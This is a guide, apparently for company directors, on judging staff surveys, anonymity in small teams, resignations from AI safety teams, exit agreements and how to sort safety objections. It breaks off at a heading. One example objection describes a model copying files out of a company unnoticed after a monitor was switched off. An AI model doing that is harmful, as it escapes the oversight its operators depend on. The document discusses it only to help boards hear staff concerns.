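A low response rate can hide many unreported problems. Suppose a company invites the 300 people who work on its models and 210 reply, a rate of 70%. Of these, 60 noticed a problem and 18 of the 60 told nobody, so the seen-but-not-raised rate is 18 ÷ 210, or about 9%. If none of the 90 people who did not reply had kept a problem to themselves, the true rate would be 6%. If all of them had, it would be 36%. With a 35% response rate and the same pattern of answers, the limits would be 3% and 68%. The real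 figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but 9% gives a director little reassurance when about two-thirds of the staff did not answer. The survey firm can get some idea of what the missing answers would have been by comparing early replies with those that came only after the last reminder, since late repliers probably resemble the people who never replied.

An AI company should report survey results only for groups above a minimum size, to protect anonymity. It should also weight results by headcount, as the UK board did, so that a small department with many replies does not dominate the average. It should then compare each team's results with that team's earlier ones, and executives' answers with safety staff's answers to the same question. If 80% of executives and 45% of safety staff say there is enough time for testing, the committee has a specific gap to ask about, even if the company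 average looks acceptable.

The committee should see the full spread of answers to every question, because a single score can hide the most important result. The UK board scored "strongly agree" as 100, "neither" as 50 and "strongly disagree" as 0. A team of ten who all answered "neither" would score 50, and so would a team in which five strongly agreed and five strongly disagreed. The second team probably has a serious dispute, which the average would not show.

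The directors should also receive each team's response rate, the exact wording of the questions, and every written comment. The survey firm may need to remove details that would identify a comment's writer, but it should tell the committee how many comments it edited. Managers should have no part in choosing which comments directors read, though they can send their own explanation of the results separately.

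The company should tell staff the main results within a few weeks, along with what it will do about them. If the results are bad, the committee can use the Dutch method and ask outside interviewers to trace one recent release decision from the first test to the final approval. For example, if 12 people report feeling pressure to soften a finding, the interviews could establish who applied the pressure and whether the finding reached the people who approved the release.

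## Anonymity and small numbers in safety teams

A survey of 5,000 people can easily conceal the identities of the dozen who felt pressure to soften a safety finding, but one worried person in a safety team of ten is hard to keep anonymous. That team may also be the only part of the company that has seen the model fail.

Reporting channels have the same difficulty, because the details that make a report useful also show who wrote it. Suppose 400 people work on a company's models and four were watching when a test ended early. Any of the 400 could have written that testing was rushed. If the report gives the date and the reason the test stopped, the author is one of the four, and if only one of them read the error log, mentioning the log identifies that person. At Anthropic, anyone who objects to a passage found only in the complete Risk Report must have access to that version, which the company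 is only required to give to 200 people.

Good technology does not solve the problem of anonymity in small teams. An Anthropic employee described an earlier version of the company's anonymous reporting line in an online discussion. An outside firm ran the site, staff could open it from a private device, and a random password let them return to answer questions without giving a name. The employee conceded that if only one person could have written a report, the company could do little to protect them beyond its promise not to retaliate.

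Companies can rarely guarantee anonymity to the staff who know most about a safety concern. They can offer confidentiality, which means someone knows who raised the concern and has promised not to tell. Staff need to know which they are getting before they write anything down.

### How averages leak

A team of twelve answers a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 3.50. One person leaves, the other eleven give the same answers in the next survey, and the average is 3.64. The twelve answers added up to 42 and the eleven add up to 40, so the person who left had answered 2. Rounding to one decimal place does not help, because averages of 3.5 and 3.6 still fit only those two totals. Rounding to the nearest half point would protect the person who left, but it would hide a fall from 3.7 to 3.3.

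Some of the eleven will usually have changed their answers between surveys, so a manager who does this calculation gets only a good estimate. Within a single survey, the subtraction is exact. If a department of 30 averages 3.60 and its larger team of 24 averages 3.75, anyone can work out that the remaining six averaged 3.00, even if the survey firm hides their result because the group is too small. To prevent this, the firm also has to hide either the department's average or the larger team's.

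If a firm splits the results for a safety group of 60 by three offices, three lengths of service and two ranks, it creates 18 groups averaging just over three people. Unanimous results reveal everyone's answers, however large the group. If all 20 members of a team strongly disagree that the safeguards are adequate, the average score is 1.0 and their manager knows how each of them answered. A firm can avoid this by reporting very high and very low results only as a range, such as "more than 80%".

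### What a minimum group size hides

Survey firms commonly show results only for groups of at least 5 to 10 respondents. Because the minimum applies to respondents rather than team members, a team with a 60% response rate needs 17 members to meet a minimum of 10. Anthropic's societal impacts team had nine members when the company employed more than 2,000 people, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of the team. With a minimum of 10, its results would stay hidden even if all nine replied.

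A team's result can also disappear when a board would most want it. Suppose a survey firm only reports results for groups with at least eight replies, and nine members of a twelve-person team answer in spring. By autumn, two of those nine have resigned and another has stopped answering surveys. With only six replies, the committee sees a blank, which it could mistake for an administrative detail. The survey firm should always tell the committee which groups it has hidden and how many people in each replied last time.

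Merging a small team's results with its neighbours' satisfies the minimum group size but hides the team's opinion. If seven of eight safety researchers and six of 60 engineers say that the safeguards are inadequate, the merged figure is 13 out of 68, or 19%, which a director could reasonably take for ordinary grumbling. The committee could set a lower minimum for itself than for managers, since it has less reason to work out who said what and less knowledge that would help it do so. This works only if the committee keeps the small-group results from managers.

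### What 18 answers can show

If 18 of the 30 people in a safety group answer a survey and six of them say the safeguards are inadequate, the share of the whole group who think so could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The 12 who did not reply could all disagree with those six or all agree with them. The width of this range always equals the share of people who did not reply, so a committee that wants a range no wider than 10 points needs at least 27 answers. The range is reliable only if everyone who replied understood the question and answered honestly.

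If, six months later, nine of 18 say the safeguards are inadequate, the range becomes 30% to 70%. The reported figure has risen from 33% to 50%, but the two ranges overlap so much that the true share could have fallen. The committee should not present the increase as a trend.

The lower limit is more useful than the estimate. At least six people whose job is to judge safeguards think these are inadequate, whatever the other 12 think. A director can ask what those six have seen without knowing the exact share.

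### Hiding answers with chance

Randomised response is a method that lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own view. Each person privately flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever they think. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere, but the survey firm knows that a quarter of all answers should be yeses produced by the coins alone. It can correct for them:

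*estimated share = 2 × (share who said yes − 25%)*

If 12 of 30 people (40%) say yes, the estimated true share is 30%. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is about 18 percentage points if the 30 people are a sample from a larger group. If they are the whole group, it is about 16, because the coins alone add that much error. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly two-thirds. The estimate is about as precise as one from an ordinary survey of seven people. If fewer than a quarter of the 30 say yes, the formula gives a share below zero.

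The protection is also partial. If a manager thinks a third of the team is worried, seeing one person's "yes" should raise the manager's estimate of the chance that this person is worried to 60%. Some people also refuse to say "yes" to something they don't believe, even when the coin tells them to, which makes the estimated share of worried staff too low.

Differential privacy is a more general way of setting such limits. It requires that any published result be almost equally likely whatever one person answered. A number called ε (epsilon) sets how close the probabilities must be, and a smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 1, one person's answer can change the chance of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. The coin method meets the same definition with a factor of 3. Usually, people answer truthfully and the survey firm adds a random number to the total before publishing it. This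 is much more accurate than the coin method, but staff must trust the firm with their real answers.

The more figures the firm publishes, the more random noise each one needs, because each new figure reveals a little more about everyone. If eight questions share one ε, the noise in each is eight times as large as it would be for a single question. The table gives the typical error that each method adds, in percentage points.

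| People answering | Coin method, one question | Noise added by the firm, one question | Noise added by the firm, eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 14 | More than 100 |
| 30 | 16 | 5 | 38 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 1 | Under 0.1 | 0.2 |

Differential privacy suits a company that wants to publish many results about hundreds or thousands of staff. It adds random noise to each result, which prevents anyone from working out one person's answer by subtracting one average from another. With ten people it is close to useless, because any method that hides one person among ten must also hide most of what the ten think. It also doesn't protect the author of a written comment or hotline report, whom somebody can recognise from its content.

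### Anthropic's surveys on replacing researchers

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to decide whether the model needed further safeguards under its scaling policy. The policy required them for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Automated tests could no longer settle whether the model could do this because it passed most of them.

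The 16 respondents judged whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the five who did not say it was unlikely had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

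Some of this correction was reasonable, since people do misread survey questions. But Anthropic contacted only the five whose answers implied more risk, so any of the other eleven who had misread the question in the other direction kept their original answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered whether the model met the threshold. The accurate summary was that, after the follow-ups, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its Risk Report.

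METR thought that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five staff strongly, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Staff at other companies who hear that a worrying answer leads to a direct message may give a reassuring one next time. One possible remedy, based on Anthropic's own reporting line, is to identify people by a password instead of a name, so that a survey firm could ask them to clarify their answers without learning who they are.

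The wording was a more serious weakness. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would still have produced 0 out of 16 if all 16 people had privately put the chance at an alarming 40%. The survey's title named the safety level that the company was trying to rule in or out, and the table containing the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option for a chance below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

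METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The survey alone would probably not have convinced METR. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also accepted the release but was alarmed that the case against stricter safeguards depended on an employee survey.

In April 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview. Judged by the headline figures alone, the results look very different from February's.

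| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Possible within three months | 3 (likely) | 4 (50% chance) |
| Follow-up | All five contacted | None |
| Result reported | 0 of 16 | 1 of 18, and 4 of 18 |

Before any follow-up, the share was 5 of 16 (31%) and then 5 of 18 (28%), so opinion had barely changed. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would also have lowered the April numbers, but it did not hold one. The original answers are the better series for a board to follow, with any changes shown next to them.

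By then Anthropic relied mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement of its daily experience with the model. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic again gave daily use as the most important factor, and supported it with failures drawn from 886 uses of the model and with unpublished internal measures. This evidence covers far more work than 16 opinions do, but it depends more on one officer's judgement, and outsiders cannot check the internal measures.

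The small sample also distorted the productivity results. The 16 people's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their output ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If one person gave the 700% answer, the other 15 averaged about 115%. Publishing the highest and lowest answers from such a small group could also compromise anonymity, because colleagues may guess who gave them from how people talk about the model.

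A larger sample would have helped with this, but it would not correct an error that respondents share. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. According to The Decoder, the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower because research by METR had found that developers overestimate such gains. When METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI had changed the value of their work, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about that research.

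A company that surveys only its experts will have few respondents, but if it widens the survey it will include people who are guessing. Anthropic included people in general research and maintenance roles because heavy users might work on tasks that are unusually easy to automate. But it also accepted that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it, and METR doubted that staff who had hardly used a model could say how far it might improve.

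### Other ways to hear from ten people

An outside interviewer can talk to every member of a small team, ask what they mean, and pass on the substance without the names. METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of the effort this takes. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

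METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. METR could state its main conclusions and say that there had been redactions. A board that hires an interviewer itself can see everything except the names. It should agree with the interviewer in advance when they may break confidence, for example to prevent imminent harm, and tell staff the terms before they talk. It should also ask its lawyers whether a court could order the interviewer to hand over the notes, since no promise of confidence can override such an order.

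Pooling several surveys of the same team gives enough answers to pass a minimum group size, but it delays warnings. If three of ten people are worried in each of three surveys and eight are worried in the fourth, the pooled figure is 17 out of 40, or 43%, and the committee would not learn that most of the team is now worried. The 40 answers also come from the same ten people, so they should count for less than 40 separate opinions.

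Companies could instead ask their safety teams identical questions and pool the answers, as British banks did through the Financial Services Culture Board. Five teams of 30 would make a pool of 150 people. A director would learn how worried safety staff were across the industry and could compare the company with the average of the others. However, competitors would need a very good reason to take part, because each could subtract its own answers from the total to get the combined result of the others. With so few frontier developers, that result would cover only a few companies, and if only two took part, each would know the other's result exactly.

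The survey firm can report themes instead of scores. It might tell the committee that several people doubt whether monitoring covers all internal use of a model, without giving a number or quoting anyone. It should paraphrase comments, because colleagues may recognise a phrase. The committee then can't track trends, and the writer may soften the message, as managers did at Wells Fargo. If a theme needs at least three people behind it, the report will also leave out warnings that only one person is in a position to give, which are the most serious kind.

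That person needs a director to talk to. In a conversation, the director can ask questions and judge how sure the employee is, which isn't possible with a survey of ten people. But the employee can lose that contact when the director leaves, and knowing the board did not save Mikita Balesni's job at OpenAI. If staff see a director only when something is wrong, asking for a meeting is as revealing as signing a report. An outside director could meet each of the ten alone once a year, whether or not they have anything to say. That would take about ten hours, and nobody could tell from the calendar who had raised a concern.

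## Reading departures from safety teams

People who have resigned can say things that would have been too risky to write in a survey of ten people. Resignations are also the staff evidence that outsiders see most easily, so a director often reads about one in a news story that gives a reason for it. The director needs to know whether that reason came from the person who left or is a reporter's guess.

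### Departures since 2024

The best-documented losses are OpenAI's in 2024. In May, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI dissolved it after Leike left. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

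The claim that about half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left is based on a fall from 30 people to 16, a loss of 47%. Kokotajlo was counting from outside the company by then, and both his numbers are approximate. If the group had shrunk from 28 to 18, the loss would be 36%. OpenAI defended its safety record in response but gave Goldman no count of its own.

The reasons for the departures are less certain than their number. Leike blamed the company directly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Kokotajlo suspected that most of the others shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he could not speak for all of them. At least two gave a different account. Sutskever wrote that he was confident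 OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". John Schulman, a cofounder on Goldman's list of departures, went to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment research, and said a lack of support for that work at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. Both men may have been tactful, but Leike's statement is not enough to show that they left in protest.

Miles Brundage also left OpenAI in October 2024. He had led a team that advised on policies to prepare the company and society for advanced AI (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving (Obsolete, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left, and called the race to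 AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune 2025).

Unrelated departures can easily look like one story when they are reported close together. Within a few days in February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans (CNN (2026)). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was "in peril" from several crises, including AI. The same week, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up the seven-person team. The stated reasons have little in common. The timing also partly reflects when the news was published, since OpenAI had dismissed Beiermeister in January.

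The departures of autumn 2026 should be read with the same care. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an Atlantic essay on October 3. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also said the company's "culture is broken" in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

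Six days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A board paper that listed "four safety exits" for that period would combine one resignation over culture with three dismissals whose cause is in dispute.

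Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September would not appear in a count of safety exits. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026: *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

The public record for other companies is thinner. At xAI, three members of a small safety team announced around January 2026 that they were leaving but gave no reasons. Two people from Google DeepMind signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter. Ramana Kumar had already left, and Neel Nanda still leads a research team there, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. A short list of exits may mean that fewer people left or that they left quietly.

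### Teams that disappear

Some safety staff stop doing safety work without leaving the company. OpenAI has broken up three teams since 2024, and reports differ on whether it broke up a fourth.

| Team | Its work | What happened | Where its staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 | Some left, and some moved to teams where they could do similar work |
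| AGI Readiness | Advising on preparation for AGI | Dissolved in October 2024, when Brundage left | Other teams |
| Mission alignment | Promoting the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Disbanded by February 2026 | All seven moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | Disbanded at the end of July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Existing teams, under the head of safety |

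Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, presents the closure of the mission alignment team as part of a restructuring of safety work, while OpenAI called it routine. The team promoted OpenAI's mission and did not test models, so a director should probably not count it as a lost safety team.

The Preparedness case matters more. Both sides accept that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and nobody appears to have lost a job (TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). TNW gives a fair argument for the change, which is that people who assess risks beside the engineers know the models better and can more easily get a warning acted on. In August, after the change, OpenAI slowed a model whose hacking ability had reached its critical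 threshold. The argument against the change is that no single team now sees every kind of risk and the assessors sit closer to the people who want to release the model.

Exit figures would not have shown these changes at OpenAI. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, stayed at the company to work on a narrower subject. OpenAI had earlier moved another head of the team, Aleksander Mądry, to other work, which a former senior employee told Obsolete was particularly alarming. When a company reorganises a safety team, directors should ask for a list of the team's former tasks, showing who now does each one, how many hours they have for it, and who manages them.

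### How many people leave anyway

Whether four exits in a quarter is a lot depends on how many people normally leave. AI companies do not routinely publish turnover for their safety teams. The best-known retention figures for whole companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles such as those on LinkedIn. In 2025 it reported the share of new hires still at each company after two years. If the same share leaves each year, that share is 1 − √(two-year retention).

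| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

These figures predate the stock market listings of 2026 and cover everyone from sales staff to researchers. People are slow to update their profiles after leaving, which makes retention look better than it is. New hires may also leave at a different rate from people who have been at a company for five years.

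A yearly turnover of 15% is in the middle of this range, so it is a reasonable starting point. A safety team of 40 would then lose 6 people a year, or 1.5 a quarter. If people leave independently of one another, the chance that four or more leave in the same quarter is:

*1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2 + 1.5³/6) ≈ 7%*

The chance that at least one quarter in a year looks this bad is 1 − 0.934⁴, or about 24%. This result depends heavily on the normal departure rate.

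| Yearly turnover | Expected exits a quarter | Chance of four or more in a quarter | Chance of at least one such quarter in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 7% | 24% |
| 20% | 2 | 14% | 46% |

People rarely count exits by calendar quarter. If a director looks at any three consecutive months instead, the chance of finding four exits at some point in the year rises from 24% to about 40%. A reporter who follows five companies with teams like this would find at least one calendar quarter with four exits in about 74% of years, even if nothing was wrong at any of the companies.

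Suppose that a serious dispute over safety would double the team's turnover to 30%. Four or more people would then leave in about 35% of quarters, five times as often as usual. A director who had put the chance of such a dispute at 10% should raise it to about 37% after a quarter with four exits. That is enough to justify asking questions, but not to conclude that there is a dispute. Fewer than four people would leave in about 65% of quarters during a dispute, so a quarter with few exits is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

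Ordinary turnover is very unlikely to explain the safety staff departures at OpenAI in 2024. A group of 30 with 15% annual turnover would lose about 3 people in eight months, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 3 in a million. Even with 30% turnover, the chance would be about 0.4%. But these estimates assume that people decide to leave independently, and not all of them did. When a company dissolves a team, everyone on it has a reason to look for another job at the same time, whatever they think about safety.

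### Finding out what a cluster means

Since the number of exits shows so little, a director has to look at who left and in what circumstances. Rank is a useful clue because senior people, such as Sutskever and Leike, who jointly led one team, know about decisions that junior researchers never hear of. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan). If he is right, a senior exit is more likely to be about safety, although senior people also get the best outside offers.

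Similar reasons for leaving are more convincing when people reached them separately. Leike and Robinson did different work and resigned more than two years apart, and both said that product launches were crowding out safety. Robinson had presumably read Leike's statement, but he had also worked on 12 launches himself. Four friends who resign in the same week with the same explanation may all be relying on the same evidence.

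If three of the four people who left gave notice within a month after a decision to shorten testing, that decision is worth reviewing. The company should use the date each person gave notice, because their last working day can be months later. It should also check how often it makes such decisions. A company that makes one contested decision a month will find one shortly before any resignation.

Where departing staff go next also helps in interpreting why they left. Two former OpenAI researchers who signed the right-to-warn letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Chang (2026) notes in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several others had also moved there before OpenAI's safety chief left in July. People who leave to do the same kind of work for a competitor may have lost faith in their employer or just had a better offer.

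The strongest check is to compare the safety team's departure rate with that of similar staff in the same company. Suppose 4 of 40 safety researchers (10%) leave in a quarter. If 36 of 360 other researchers with similar pay and experience also leave, the cause is probably company-wide, such as a rival's hiring campaign. If only 14 of the 360 leave (about 4%), the safety team may have a problem of its own. With numbers this small, the gap could still be due to chance, but it is a reason to interview the four who left.

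Many people can leave a company in a short time for ordinary reasons. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left OpenAI in 2026, according to TNW. One left to start something new, and another moved to a part-time role after being diagnosed with a chronic illness. At least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technical officer, left on the same day in 2024 as two senior researchers, one of whom has since returned.

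Staff often wait for a share sale before they resign, and employees of a newly listed company typically cannot sell their shares for several months. A wave of resignations at Anthropic soon after staff can sell would therefore be weak evidence of a safety problem, unless safety staff left at a clearly higher rate than their colleagues.

### The people who stay

A low number of departures can mislead a board as much as a high number, because staff with serious safety concerns may stay. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development, but far fewer resigned with a public warning. Marks wrote that researchers still had no reliable way to align AI systems, but he stayed at Anthropic. Four of the anonymous signatories of the right-to-warn letter were working at OpenAI at the time.

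Money keeps some people from leaving. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalls that when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees, whose shares stood to be worth millions of dollars, threatened to quit unless he came back. Others stay because they think they can do more good inside. A researcher who believes a replacement would be less careful has a good reason to stay even as the company gets worse.

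Some people also leave long after they first want to. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 and "should have just done it". He resigned in April 2024, so his worry would have appeared in exit figures at least five months late.

Departures can make other evidence, such as staff surveys, look more reassuring. Suppose 16 of 40 safety staff (40%) think the safeguards are inadequate, and 8 of those 16 resign. The next survey would find 8 of the remaining 32 worried (25%), although nobody had changed their mind. Survey results given to directors should therefore include the number of staff who have left since the previous survey.

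### What leavers could not say

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made it very hard to learn why anyone had left. The agreements permanently barred former staff from publicly criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). AIWI traces the practice to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

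Kokotajlo refused, and on May 11, 2024, he wrote online that the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The news site Vox published an investigation six days later, and the next day Altman said OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known that the agreements allowed it, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on the terms. OpenAI then told former staff that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and that it would drop the clause from its standard exit agreement. Five people have publicly confirmed their release.

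The silence of someone who left OpenAI between 2017 and May 2024 is therefore not evidence that they were content. The change also distorts comparisons over time, because part of any increase in criticism from leavers since 2024 comes from their freedom to speak.

Anthropic now has the clearest public promise not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it uses a non-disparagement clause for other purposes, people are still free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. It had already removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024. The promise is voluntary, and the parties could still disagree over what counts as a safety concern.

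The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on this point. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they disclosed no protection for people who raise safety concerns. The scores are based on public statements, so a company with a 0 may have harmless contracts. Its directors can find out by asking the legal department for every exit agreement from the past three years.

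Ordinary confidentiality agreements still bind staff after they leave. Kokotajlo signed one when he joined OpenAI, and it limited what he could say even after he refused the exit terms. A former employee who speaks vaguely in public may therefore have a specific concern, which the board could hear in full because the information belongs to the company.

### Exit interviews

Most large companies ask people why they are leaving, in an interview with human resources or on a form. The answers tend to be bland. Someone leaving may need a reference, own shares in the company or want to return one day, and gains nothing by accusing a manager who still supervises their friends. The interviewer works for the company and may have to fit the answer into a category such as "career opportunity". A researcher who joins a rival because nobody answered her concerns about testing can truthfully say she left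 for another job, without mentioning those concerns.

A committee of directors can remove some of these pressures by hiring an interviewer from outside the company. The interviewer should talk to each person twice, once before they leave and again about six months later, when references and final payments no longer matter. Questions about specific events work better than asking why the person left. The interviewer could ask when the person first thought of leaving, what had just happened, whether they had raised it with anyone, and what would have made them stay. The interviewer could also ask the same questions of a few people who turned down outside offers, since interviews with leavers alone cannot show how common a complaint is.

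Dismissed staff need an interview too, but companies often skip it. OpenAI's reasons for dismissing Beiermeister and the three researchers are incompatible with the reasons they give. Directors should receive both accounts, with the date of any concern the employee raised before coming under investigation by the company.

If three people leave a team in a quarter, the usual survey rules would hide everything they said in exit interviews, because the group is too small to report. The interviewer should instead ask each leaver what the directors may see and whether that may include their name. Many will agree to share their comments, because they no longer have a job there to lose.

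### Measures for the board

Six measures cover most of what a board needs. The company should calculate the first two over 12 months, to reduce the effect of chance, and show the raw numbers next to the percentages.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exits | Safety staff who left the company ÷ average number of safety staff | The company leaves out dismissals or contractors |
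| Transfers out | Safety staff who moved to other work ÷ average number of safety staff | People keep the title but do different work |
| Regretted losses | Leavers the company wanted to keep ÷ all leavers | Managers decide afterwards that they did not want the person |
| Time posts stay empty | Median days since each safety post fell vacant, including posts still empty | The company cancels the post |
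| Safety share | Safety staff ÷ all staff | The company widens its definition of safety work |
| Safety reasons | Leavers who told the outside interviewer that a safety concern was a main reason ÷ leavers interviewed | The most worried people decline the interview |

A board needs both the exit rate and the transfer rate to see how many people a team has lost. Suppose a team of 40 has two resignations, one dismissal and three transfers to a product team in one quarter. A paper that mentions only the resignations would show a loss of 5%, but the team has lost 15% of its people. When OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team, the exit rate would have been zero and the transfer rate 100%.

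Managers can keep hindsight from distorting the regretted-loss rate by naming, once a year, the people they would try hard to keep. If six people leave and four of them were on the list, the rate is 67%. The list is sensitive. A manager might also leave off someone who often raises concerns, so the committee should compare the list with the log of concerns.

The share of a company's staff who work on safety can fall even if nobody leaves. If a company grows from 2,000 to 5,000 employees and its safety staff from 40 to 60, it can truthfully report that its safety team grew by half, even though the team's share of staff fell from 2% to 1.2%. Headcount is only a rough guide because AI does a growing part of the work, so directors should also ask what share of computing power goes to safety research and testing.

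The committee can collect the last measure without waiting for a cluster of departures. Its chair could offer a private conversation to everyone who leaves safety work, including people who transfer inside the company. At 15% turnover, a team of 40 would mean about six conversations a year, plus a few for transfers. One of those people may be able to explain, for example, why a test ended early.

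## Separating safety objections from other disagreement

Staff at AI companies have objected to military contracts, the speed of the AI race and their chief executive, as well as to safety testing. A resignation from a safety team, or a letter from current staff to the directors, may therefore not be about a safety test. A board that treats every objection as a safety warning may mistake a dispute over a contract for evidence of a failing safeguard. But if managers decide which objections count as safety warnings, they can leave out the ones they would rather not answer.

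### Four questions, in order

Whoever sorts the objections can ask the same questions about each one:

1. Does it name a hazard and a way the hazard could cause harm? If so, it goes into the safety log that the responsible committee reads.
2. Does it say that someone broke a rule or a commitment? If so, an investigator compares what the company promised with what people did.
3. Could evidence settle it? If so, somebody collects the evidence, before the decision if possible.
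4. Does it concern what the company should be for? If so, it goes to the directors as a question about the company's purpose, which no test can answer.

An objection can get a yes to more than one of the four questions, and a later yes never cancels an earlier one. The order matters because nearly every serious worry about AI also touches on the company's purpose, so a reviewer who started with that question could file the worry as a debate about values and stop reading. An objection that gets a no to all four questions, such as a complaint about a bonus, can go to human resources.

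An employee can name a hazard by describing a plausible chain of events, without proof or a probability. For example, "We turned off the monitor for internal use, so a model could copy files out of the company unnoticed" names a hazard. If an objection doesn't name one, such as "This launch is reckless," the company should ask the employee what they have seen before sorting it, because frightened people often write vaguely on purpose. Hazards should include deliberate misuse by a customer as well as accidents.

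It also helps to ask whether the author would still object if the system worked exactly as intended. If so, at least part of the objection is about the system's purpose.

### Google and military work

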